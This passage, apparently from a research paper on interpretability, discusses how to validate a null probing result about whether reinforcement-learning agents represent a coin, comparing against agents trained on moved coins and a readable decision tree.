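A null result would be more convincing if the same method worked on a network that certainly uses the coin, such as the agents that learned to fetch moved coins. If several kinds of probe detected the coin in every layer of those agents and in no layer of the default agent, a missing representation would be the best explanation, though the default agent might still store the coin in a form that none of the probes could read. This doubt does not arise for the decision tree because a person can read its tests.
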